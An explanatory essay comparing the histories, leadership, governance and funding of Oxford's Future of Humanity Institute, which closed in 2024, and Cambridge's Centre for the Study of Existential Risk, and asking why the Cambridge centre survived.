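# Why Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk outlasted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

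## What were the two centres, and what became of them?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford studied humanity's future, above all the dangers that could cut it short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies much the same subject. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started it in 2012, and it is still open. In FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the long-serving FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) calls the two "in many ways sibling institutes".

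### What they studied

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second category includes futures in which people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can end. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for the risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

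FHI used the term in this sense. Two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, refined it in 2015 by tying it to the expected value of the future, which made extinction one of several ways to lose that value. Cambridge's wording is looser. The University of Cambridge's donor page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the whole species, which leaves out the tyranny. On its home page, the Centre describes its subject as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse". A collapse that lasted three centuries and then ended would fit that description without being existential in FHI's sense.

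According to the closing notice on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) aimed to bring together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists and to shield them from ordinary academic pressures while they worked on such questions. Sandberg describes a routine in which FHI picked up a topic that others had overlooked, showed that progress on it was possible, attracted people to it, then handed it on and started again. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set itself a more conventional task. Its *About us* page lists its research areas as biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence and the general management of extreme technological risk, and puts reducing risk alongside studying it. Rees told Physics Today (2026) that his worst nightmares are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global electricity and internet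 networks.

### What a research centre is inside a British university

A centre of this kind normally has a name, a director and a budget but is not a separate legal body. The university employs its staff and signs its grant agreements, and leaves much of the daily administration to a host faculty, school or institute, which handles the contracts and keeps the accounts. The director can raise money and choose topics, but needs the host's cooperation to hire anyone or spend the money.

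Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy hosted FHI. According to Sandberg, even after the funder and the university had approved a grant, FHI could not use the money until it reached an account within the Faculty. Faculty members from outside FHI also sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that this pushed some of its choices towards researchers whose work the wider academic community could follow.

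A host unit can end a centre without dissolving it. Most researchers in such centres hold fixed-term contracts, so a centre empties if its host stops approving new hires and later stops renewing contracts. According to FHI's closing notice, the Faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

Above the host unit the two universities use different words for much the same thing. Oxford groups its faculties and departments into four academic divisions, and Cambridge groups its own into six schools. (Oxford has "schools" too, which can confuse. The Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first money, supports interdisciplinary research across the university and is not a layer in this hierarchy.)

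FHI therefore sat within the Faculty of Philosophy, which was part of the university's Humanities Division. Oxford's archive record for the final report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute (2024), lists Sandberg under that division and faculty. CSER now sits within the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which, judging by CSER's recruitment, appears to be part of the School of Arts and Humanities. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's advertisement for a new director, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), directed questions about the application process to that School's personnel team.

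CSER sits, and FHI sat, on the humanities side of its university, and the clearest difference is in their parent bodies. FHI was part of a philosophy faculty, which has a discipline to teach and its own posts to fill. CSER is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge set up to hold interdisciplinary centres and announced as a way of bringing three existing ones "under one banner". The Institute dates from 2023, when CSER was already about eleven years old, so it cannot explain CSER's survival before then.

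### The two histories side by side

The Oxford dates below come from Sandberg's report and FHI's closing notice. The Cambridge dates come mostly from CSER's own announcements, including *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021) and *CSER new Director* (2023).

| Year | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Opens, for an initial three years | |
| 2008 | Holds a conference on global catastrophic risk; still has only about three salaried researchers besides the director | |
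| 2011 | Holds its first conference devoted to AI | Price and Tallinn discuss catastrophic risk in a Copenhagen taxi |
| 2012 | | The three founders announce the centre |
| 2015 | | First postdoctoral researchers start work in September |
| 2019 | Peaks at around 40 staff | |
| 2020 | Faculty of Philosophy freezes hiring and fundraising | |
| 2021 | Moves to new offices; its largest team leaves to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI | Marks its tenth anniversary in December |
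| 2023 | Faculty announces that it will not renew the remaining contracts | Joins the new Institute for Technology and Humanity; Matthew Connelly becomes director in July |
| 2024 | Closes on 16 April | Advertises for a new director in November |
| 2025 | | S. M. Amadae becomes director in March |
| 2026 | | Launches an open course on nuclear weapons in May |

On 16 April 2024 itself, CSER's news page carried a new commentary on rules for net-zero emissions.

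CSER's starting date is less certain than it looks in the table. The anniversary notice counts from the taxi ride in 2011. Most other accounts give 2012, but *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, which FHI staff wrote about nine months after the founders' announcement, records that the founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding. If a research centre begins when it has researchers, 2015 would also be a fair date.

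### CSER in 2026

Cambridge's own pages leave little doubt that CSER is still active. CSER and the University of Helsinki produced a free textbook to accompany the open course. The University of Cambridge's news story about it, *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, presents Amadae as the director, and the university's index page *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* dates the story to 5 May 2026. In late August the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed CSER on its home page as one of its three centres, and in September Cambridge's fundraising office was still inviting donations to it.

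Amadae is a political scientist who works on nuclear war and security. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she came from a tenured post in Helsinki. The directorship was advertised in 2024, seven months after FHI closed. The job was initially for one year and open to people on secondment from another employer, and a permanent post was conditional on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The director's duties included leading efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Amadae has stayed beyond the first year, and was still director in June 2026, according to the Institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae*.

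The centre's size is harder to pin down. In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed 18 people as full-time staff. One of them managed the whole Institute for Technology and Humanity, and ten of the other 17 were researchers, including a temporary research assistant. CSER's undated *About us* page mentions "a full-time team of fourteen". The Institute's *People* page showed 53 names in May 2026, but these cover all three of its centres. Another Cambridge list, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, still included in August 2026 people whom CSER had moved to its alumni page by early 2025. A reasonable guess for 2026 is somewhere in the teens.

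### What "outlasted" means

CSER has outlasted FHI only in that it stayed open after FHI closed. FHI lasted almost 19 years, while CSER is about 14 years old. CSER would have to stay open until 2031 to match FHI, or until about 2034 counting from when its first researchers started.

Comparing the two centres at the same age makes it harder to argue that CSER was the sturdier design. FHI was 14 in October 2019, when its offices reached what Sandberg calls "the point of maximal density", with around 40 staff, desks in every conceivable space and standing room only at research meetings. CSER at a similar age has perhaps half as many people or fewer, and recently had a director on a one-year post. I suspect that in late 2019, the year before the freeze began, there was little reason to expect FHI to be the one that would close within five years.

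CSER's survival so far is therefore weak evidence about which way of building a centre lasts longer, and two cases could not settle that anyway. The narrower question is why a host faculty at Oxford decided to let a well-known institute lapse, while nobody at Cambridge has so far done the same to CSER.

Many of FHI's former staff have also carried on its research elsewhere since it closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, once FHI's largest team, is still operating. FHI's closing notice mentions AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and university centres that now work on questions FHI was once almost alone in studying.

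### Who has given evidence

Most of what the public knows about FHI's end comes from people who worked there. Sandberg describes his report as an oral history from some of the institute's members, warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and says his colleagues would emphasise different things. He had input from other staff and includes a chapter on where FHI failed, but he is a party to the dispute and blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for a "gradual suffocation". The journalist Tom Ough has also written about the institute, in a magazine article and in a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. FHI's closing notice recommends both.

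Oxford has issued one short, general statement, and its Faculty of Philosophy has not published its own account. Sandberg's dates are therefore fairly reliable, but his explanation of the Faculty's actions remains one side's view.

The record at Cambridge is thin in a different way. CSER's staff have written web pages, job advertisements and progress reports, including a report every six months for the Management Board, which CSER also released in a public version. Centres write such documents to inform supervisors and attract support, and seldom mention quarrels with the host university in them. No one has written an equivalent of Sandberg's report for CSER, perhaps because centres tend to get that kind of history only when they close. Because we can read about the friction at Oxford but not about any at Cambridge, it is easy to overrate how smoothly things went at CSER.

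## Who founded each centre, and who ran it?

One philosopher founded FHI and directed it until it closed. CSER's three founders handed the daily running of the centre to someone else, and that job has since changed hands four times.

### Bostrom's three-year project

Nick Bostrom had little standing at Oxford when he won the funding for FHI. He was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, a position usually held by early-career researchers on short contracts. He was Swedish and had studied philosophy, mathematics and artificial intelligence at the University of Gothenburg, then done postgraduate work in physics and computational neuroscience. He was also a transhumanist, part of a loose community that wants to use technology to lengthen human lives and expand human abilities. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks.

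The money came from James Martin (d. 2013), an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom learned that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. FHI staff say that the university sat the two men together at a dinner and that Bostrom won Martin over during the meal. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he cannot remember which dinner happened when. The two probably did have dinner, but the claim that it won Martin over is folklore.

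In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Sandberg writes that the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started, because academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. Through the ordinary academic route, Bostrom would probably have waited many years for an institute, if he got one at all. Martin's support also put him in charge of FHI before he had held a senior post in the Faculty that housed it.

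The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened in 2003, shared its offices with FHI, and Heather Bradshaw-Martin of that centre helped Bostrom set up and name the new institute. Bostrom hired three researchers. Sandberg, one of the first, started in January 2006 after an interview with Faculty staff, so FHI had a working team within months of the gift. Bostrom remained its only director for almost 19 years, though Sandberg's report jokingly calls FHI a "three-year project".

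### How Bostrom ran FHI

Bostrom aimed to find clever people and keep them free of distractions. FHI staff did not have to teach, and they felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. According to Sandberg, the institute gave structure, plans and hierarchy "minimal weight" and held very few organisational or planning meetings. People met mostly to argue about ideas or hear about each other's research.

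He protected his own time in the same way. According to Ough, he came in during the afternoon, made a vegetable smoothie in the kitchen and then worked alone into the small hours. This schedule helped him keep in touch with his wife, who worked in Montreal, and their son. He spent the other half of the year with them. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs in her five years at FHI and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Bostrom also kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard. He told Ough its workings were "shrouded in mystery", and staff believed he changed it at night when nobody was around.

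Bostrom interfered little in research. Once FHI had more money, in the second half of the 2010s, its researchers could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. Allan Dafoe built the AI governance team this way from 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, led the Research Scholars Programme, which from 2018 brought young researchers to the institute for two years. Bostrom seems to have been far less relaxed about small administrative matters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was an administrator at FHI for four years, remembers him as stubborn about everything from cups to fonts. Sandberg remembers the same trait more fondly. The two of them argued for years about how concave the edges of the diamond in FHI's logo should be.

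FHI used short contracts to handle some of what managers do elsewhere. Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so FHI hired people for two or three years and then decided whether to keep them. He guesses that about 30% of staff received an offer to extend. Bostrom could therefore hire unusual people without having to keep those who didn't work out. A drawback, presumably, was that people who had learned how the institute worked kept leaving.

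A handful of administrators did the work that nobody else did. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom praises their heroic effort. He mentions a Yale Law School graduate who began by volunteering for the lowest office tasks, and weeks when Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day. But the organisation he describes had too few managers.

Cotton-Barratt made that criticism when he resigned in August 2021, in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, and later with Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom was a bad delegator, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relations with the university. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes the letter as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt told him in 2024 that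 he had written it in the hope of helping FHI become "the best version of itself". Bostrom thought it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed a habit of extreme openness among effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and he believed the letter did harm once it reached the Faculty.

Other insiders made similar complaints. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden signals that things were going wrong. She said his stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but perhaps a bad one in the head of an institute with politics to manage. She also criticises FHI's research, so she was not a neutral witness. Sandberg is much more loyal, but he too thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew, and he mentions lack of delegation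 as one of the dangers. These three had different attitudes to Bostrom and no obvious shared motive, so the charge is probably fair.

This criticism applies to the later FHI, though. A director who hardly meets anyone can run a group of four, but by 2019 FHI had around 40 people and its director's habits had not changed much.

### Three founders and a board

Two of CSER's three founders already had standing at Cambridge. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn in 2011 and then brought in Martin Rees. The three agreed to found a centre, which had a website by June 2012. Price was the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Rees, one of the university's best-known scientists, was a member of the House of Lords and the Astronomer Royal, an honorary title for an eminent astronomer. Tallinn was a software entrepreneur from outside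 the university who shared their worries.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes the founders' aim as "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards the subject. Price and Rees could reasonably hope to do that because they were already Cambridge academics, whereas Bostrom had to bring in outside money and build an institute around himself.

In 2013 FHI's staff counted setting up CSER among their highest priorities, partly because a high-profile centre at Cambridge would make the field more respectable and academics as prominent as Rees and Price could influence policy and public opinion. By then Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined CSER's advisory board.

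CSER's founders were prestigious but slow to set it up. Soon after they announced the centre in November 2012, Price approached FHI about applying for grants together, and nine months later FHI's staff admitted that progress had been a little slow. In April 2015 Hebden was still describing CSER as "a meeting of minds" without a physical home. CSER took three years to go from announcement to research team, while FHI took a few months. Money probably explains most of the difference, since Bostrom already had a grant when he started and the Cambridge founders did not. But Price and Rees also had other careers, so the centre needed someone else to do the work.

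A board of senior professors supervised whoever ran CSER. The best evidence for how it worked comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the board already in place when he took the job. He recalls that most of its professors had little to do with the study of existential risk and saw things quite differently from him. The Management Board presumably received CSER's six-monthly reports. According to CSER, by January 2025 it also had a separate advisory board, whose members included Rees, Tallinn, the Cambridge professors William Sutherland and Susan Owens, and a number of outsiders.

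### Ó hÉigeartaigh at both centres

Ó hÉigeartaigh joined FHI in 2011. He says he repaired its relations with the Faculty's head of administration by meeting him monthly. He then became CSER's founding executive director, and for a time he worked for both centres. Sandberg says he played a crucial part in creating CSER. According to his profile at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, he developed CSER "from concept to physical centre", working out its research vision with the founders, securing its funding and recruiting its researchers. Academics generally write their own profiles, but Sandberg's account supports this one.

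So the two centres were not independent. An FHI administrator built CSER and became its first manager, and Bostrom encouraged him to take the post. CSER's different behaviour therefore can't be explained by his not knowing how FHI worked. He had watched FHI closely for years, and thought it wasted a great deal of effort on fights with the university that had little to do with its ideas.

After FHI closed, Ó hÉigeartaigh compared his position at Cambridge with Bostrom's at Oxford. He wrote that Bostrom had enough power and influence to do something unusual, while he himself had been too junior, nowhere near a professorship, for Cambridge to give him that kind of role. The board was in place before he arrived, and the founder whose views were closest to his own had chosen to stay hands-off, for reasons he considered sound. His job was to carry out a vision he shared with many others, who each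 had some influence over it.

He took the post somewhat reluctantly and thought about leaving in 2015, when CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived and he realised how far the arrangement might limit what he could do intellectually. He discussed resigning with Bostrom, who persuaded him that he would do most good by staying and giving what direction he could. In hindsight, he wrote, someone who wanted to realise his own vision would have done better to stay in academic work until he was a professor and then start something smaller. CSER turned out quite different from what he would have made of it, in some ways for the better and in some perhaps for the worse.

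Ó hÉigeartaigh was replying to a critic who had attacked his career, so his account is unlikely to be detached. He also said he was somewhat constrained in what he could say about CSER, and he may have held back harsher criticism. But his account was not purely defensive. He admitted to strategic mistakes of his own, and said that in Bostrom's place he would have lacked the courage to make some of the decisions Bostrom got right. He also thought Bostrom's stubbornness had both protected FHI's intellectual independence and caused much of its administrative trouble. That seems right, and it makes it hard to imagine an FHI with Bostrom's ideas but without his stubbornness.

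### CSER's heads since 2015

Four people have led CSER, one of them twice.

| In post | Head | Title | Previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2015 to 2019 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director | Administrator and research manager at FHI |
| 2019 to 2021 | Catherine Rhodes | Executive Director | Academic project manager at CSER |
| By May 2023 to July 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim Director | Former Executive Director |
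| July 2023 to about January 2025 | Matthew Connelly | Director | Professor of history at Columbia University, New York |
| Since March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director | Political scientist at the University of Helsinki |

At the first handover, the new head, Rhodes, who works on the international governance of biotechnology, had already been at CSER for three years, according to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*. The profile gives the dates of her term but not why it ended. Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned to run the centre temporarily. The next permanent head arrived between one and a half and two and a half years after Rhodes left, which is a long time for a centre that depends on grants.

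Connelly came from outside the field's usual circles. He had studied state secrecy and run a research programme on the history of planetary threats. Rees warmly endorsed him in the notice of his appointment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave the centre a grant. Its record of the grant, *University of Cambridge*, states that the money enabled CSER to fund the directorship for five years and that the centre could not have recruited Connelly without it. *New CSER Director*, another announcement of the appointment, adds that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay at CSER and spend more of his time on the governance and safety of AI.

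Connelly stayed for about 18 months. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) said in November 2024 that Columbia had offered him the post of Vice Dean for AI Initiatives, and that he would remain on the advisory board. A donor had funded five years of a director's post, but when Connelly left, CSER advertised for a successor on a one-year contract. It is unclear from the advertisement what happened to the rest of the money.

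The deputy director, Jess Bland, handled enquiries about the vacancy. Amadae arrived about two months later than the advertised start date. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, she had been directing an international master's programme in Helsinki since 2021. That may well have counted in her favour, because a permanent directorship depended on the success of CSER's own new master's degree. She had also written with Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, about machine learning and nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge was still calling her the "new Director" 14 months after she started.

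None of these handovers led to a public quarrel, and most of the predecessors kept a connection. Rhodes kept an affiliation, and Connelly was to keep his board seat. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes him as a research affiliate who directs an AI programme that CSER runs jointly with another Cambridge centre.

### When the leader errs, leaves or is suspended

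FHI had no good way of dealing with a mistake by its director. In 2019 its staff listed possible threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many people suggested some version of administrative trouble. Senior staff later discussed leaving Bostrom in charge of research and giving the management to a chief executive, but this never happened. Ough does not explain why, and he describes no board above Bostrom that could have insisted on it. People who disagreed with Bostrom could argue with him or resign, as Cotton-Barratt did. Only the Faculty had authority over him, and by then it was the other side in the dispute.

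Bostrom's suspension was worse. For part of 2023, while Oxford investigated an offensive email he had written in 1996, he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. According to Ough's sources, the university refused to discuss the institute's position with his staff because this was a matter for the director. FHI apparently had nobody else with the standing to ask. A recognised deputy would have spared people months of confusion but probably would not have saved the institute, because by then the hiring freeze had lasted more than two years and Singh, who had kept much of the administration running, was gone.

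Nobody can know whether FHI would have survived Bostrom's departure, but he told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on it in 2019 or 2020. At most university centres, someone other than the head would decide whether to close.

CSER is better protected than FHI was against its head making mistakes or leaving. The head answers to a board and can be replaced, even if the search is slow. There is no public record of Cambridge suspending a CSER head. If it did, a deputy could run the office, and Rees, at least, could get a hearing from the university. I would put more weight on this protection than on any difference in talent between the people involved.

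CSER's structure makes it harder to set a research direction than FHI's did. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole book. His change of focus was enough to redirect FHI's research. The institute held a conference on AI in January 2011 and hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, when few universities took the subject seriously. An executive director in Ó hÉigeartaigh's position would have had to persuade a board of professors from other fields, which might have worked but would surely have taken longer. CSER's heads have also had very different specialisms, from AI to biotechnology, then history and nuclear war, and a director with an initial contract of one year is badly placed to commit a centre to anything that takes ten years.

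CSER has replaced its managers several times but has not yet had to do without its patrons. Rees and Tallinn were both still on the advisory board in January 2025, more than twelve years after they helped to found the centre, though Rees had long since retired from his chair. None of the later directors has had comparable standing at Cambridge.

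## Where did the money come from, and did it decide the outcome?

FHI was well off when its decline began. In 2018, two years before the freeze, it received the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Running out of grants, a common reason for research centres to close, is therefore a poor explanation for FHI's closure. CSER seems to have had much less money throughout, though nobody appears to have added up its income as Sandberg did for FHI. Money probably affected the outcome indirectly, by changing how much FHI needed Oxford and how much work FHI made for the Faculty's administrators.

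### FHI's first decade

James Martin's gift reached FHI through the Oxford Martin School as a multi-year grant with extensions. Sandberg puts it at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The School gave another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on the long-term effects of new technology, and a private donor added £225,000. Amlin, which sells insurance to insurers, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to find out whether the industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models might be dangerous. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

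These sums come to about £4.4 million. Sandberg divides the income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His percentages fit slightly better if the £225,000 is part of the £760,000, which would lower the total to about £4.2 million. Either way, FHI's income averaged roughly £400,000 a year.

The list is not complete. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, but Sandberg gives no figure for it. He separately mentions $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and €2 million from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of academic research. The ERC money paid for work on how to make decisions under deep uncertainty without simply falling back on the precautionary principle.

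In those years FHI's largest funder was the Oxford Martin School, part of the same university. The school's director, Ian Goldin, pressed its institutes to show how their research could change the world and paid for policy work abroad when they could. Martin himself argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015 as the end of its funding, a year later than the last grant Sandberg lists. After that, FHI had no funder inside Oxford with a stake in its success, and I have the impression that its staff noticed the added freedom more than the lost support.

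FHI's early funding put pressure on its research. Sandberg writes that staff felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. He quotes an old online comment that FHI lacked focus because a shortage of unrestricted funds forced it to "chase academic funding pots". FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg says a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants.

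### The Open Philanthropy years

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, made FHI much easier to fund. FHI's most important donor from then on was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grant-maker that distributes money for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Sandberg, Open Philanthropy made two major grants to FHI, of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At full value, the 2018 grant would have provided about £4.4 million a year for three years, as much each year as FHI's entire listed income up to 2016.

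FHI never received the full value of the donation. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at the start and the rest contingent on hiring. The funder's record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists a ceiling of £13,428,434 and a commitment of $12,250,810, which was worth between £9.3 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of 2018 to 2020. (An earlier version on the Good Ventures site gives a ceiling of £13,328,434, presumably the source of the usual £13.3 million.) When Open Philanthropy last updated the amount, in January 2021, about £3.5 million to £4 million of the ceiling was still uncommitted.

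The 2017 and 2018 grants were two of eight awards to FHI on the list kept by Open Philanthropy:

| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 2016 | $115,652 |
| General support | 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| Global catastrophic risks | July 2018 | $12,250,810 |
| Doctoral places | February 2020 | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme | Probably May 2020 | $1,586,224 |
| Early-career programmes | 2021 | $3,121,861 |
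| Administration and operations | November 2021 | $400,000 |
| Survey of economists | Not known | $30,000 |
| Total | | $20,439,235 |

Open Philanthropy's awards to FHI total about £16 million. That is roughly 70% of the £23 million or so in known awards over FHI's lifetime, which also includes the listed income to 2016, the ERC grant and the Future of Life Institute money. These figures are approximate, because the awards are in three currencies and FHI probably never received some of the money. Still, FHI depended on one funder for most of its money in both periods, first one in Oxford and then Open Philanthropy in San Francisco.

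Most of the later money was formally restricted, although Sandberg calls it "generous and unrestricted". Only the 2017 grant was for general support, and it made up less than a tenth of the total. The largest parts of the 2018 award were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity research and the AI governance team, and nearly all the other awards also named a purpose. But FHI wanted to do this work anyway, so its researchers had good reason to feel free. The restrictions became a problem only when the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring, because FHI could not draw the last part of its largest grant without new staff.

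The awards were also short. The 2018 grant was for three years and the 2021 grant for two, while the Martin School had supported FHI for about nine years in all. One lesson Sandberg draws in his report is that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than big funding.

### Did FHI run out of money?

FHI's money had not run out in 2020, when the freeze began. Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed its freezes. After FHI closed, Ó hÉigeartaigh inferred from that passage that the institute had at least about £10 million in the bank in 2020.

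That is probably too high. Open Philanthropy had committed at most about £10 million of the grant by January 2021, and FHI had been spending it since 2018. If its 40 or so staff cost an average of £60,000 a year, which is only a guess, FHI was spending about £2.4 million a year, some of it from other grants. The two awards of early 2020 would have added about £2 million. A balance of £5 million to £8 million seems more likely, and would still have been enough to run the institute at its largest size for two or three years.

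Its main donor was also still willing to fund it. In 2021, during the freeze, Open Philanthropy recommended the $3.1 million for early-career programmes, to be paid through the university, according to Good Ventures. A former FHI researcher has written that the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 but could not, and that it had still taken on nobody well after the new grant. Open Philanthropy presumably expected the freeze to end. Members of the public were also sending small donations through the university, which Sandberg took as a sign that people liked the research.

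FHI's finances are much less clear for late 2023, when the Faculty decided not to renew the last contracts. Its balance then is not public. The 2018 grant should have ended in 2021 unless the donor extended it, and FHI had not been free to raise new money for about three years. FHI may have had little left that it could legally spend on those salaries. Sandberg does not mention a shortage, but he had little reason to dwell on one.

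Any shortage of money by then was probably a result of the freeze, and so of the dispute with the Faculty. A centre on fixed-term grants has to keep replacing them, so if its host forbids it to raise money, it will eventually run out, however much it had at the start.

### What is known about CSER's money

Most of the funding entries for CSER that would be comparable to FHI's are missing. Tallinn was a wealthy founder, but the size of any founding gift from him is unclear.

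| Source | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Founding money | £1.3m from James Martin's gift, 2006–2012 | Amount unclear |
| Other university money | £1.2m from the Martin School, 2012–2014 | Amount unclear |
| Industry | £0.9m from Amlin | None identified |
| Private individuals | £760,000 to 2016, perhaps £225,000 more | Cambridge still invites gifts; total unclear |
| Public research funders | €2m from the ERC, plus an EU project | Amount unclear |
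| Future of Life Institute | $1.8m to FHI researchers, 2015 | Five years of a director's post, 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Nearly $250,000 by July 2022 | Over $200,000 by June 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | $20.4m in awards | Amount unclear |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, is the only funder with comparable figures for both centres. According to the centres' wiki pages on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the Fund gave the two about the same amount. For FHI this was a small sum, a little over 1% of what Open Philanthropy awarded it. The money may have mattered more to CSER, but we can't tell without knowing CSER's total funding.

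Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, provides much of the Fund's money and helped to start the Future of Life Institute, so both outside funders listed for CSER are connected to him. But the visible part of CSER's income is probably not typical of the rest, because grant-makers in this small field publish unusually detailed records, while many gifts to a university go unannounced. The list is therefore not enough to conclude that CSER depends on Tallinn for most of its income.

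CSER had 17 full-time staff in January 2025. At the same guessed cost of £60,000 a head, that suggests a budget of roughly £1 million a year. This is less than half my estimate for FHI at its peak, so CSER did not survive by being richer.

CSER's best-documented grant, from the Future of Life Institute, paid only for a director but lasted five years, two more than FHI's largest grant. CSER later decided to tie a permanent directorship to its new master's degree, apparently to fund at least one salary from a steadier source than gifts, since a degree brings in fees every year. If the degree doesn't attract enough students, CSER will presumably have to look for a donor again.

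The University of Cambridge still takes online gifts and direct debits for CSER and refers larger donors to its Head of Development for Arts and Humanities. This shows that the university's fundraisers are willing to support CSER publicly, though a donation page costs very little to maintain and doesn't indicate how much money comes in.

### Money and independence

With its new money, FHI no longer needed most academic funders. When money was short, it had to win grants from people who expected conventional papers. Later it could pay for its own research teams and for doctoral students from law, engineering, zoology and other fields. A group in that position might stop caring what Oxford's philosophers thought of it.

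This is partly true, but FHI's attitude predated the money. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's first progress report, from April 2006, which already describes an "opportunistic research agenda" aimed at whatever would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. FHI also kept doing conventional academic work when it was rich. It had funding from the ERC, which is among the most competitive academic funders in Europe, and its staff began to publish regularly at AI conferences because AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's money probably freed FHI to follow habits it already had.

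Even with the money, FHI needed the Faculty to handle every contract and account. The money increased this dependence, because as FHI grew, there were more short contracts to advertise, process and then renew or end. One FHI administrator jokingly invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was the actual effort needed to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account.

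The public record does not show what the Faculty got in return. Universities normally charge grants something for overheads, such as offices and administrators, and charitable funders often pay less towards these than public ones do. If Open Philanthropy paid little towards overheads, the Faculty was taking on a great deal of extra work for no obvious benefit to its own teaching or research, since the grant could not pay for a lecturer in ancient philosophy, for example. If Open Philanthropy paid generously, the Faculty could have hired more administrators, and its lack of capacity is harder to excuse. In either case, the largest donation in the Faculty's history gave it surprisingly little reason to keep FHI.

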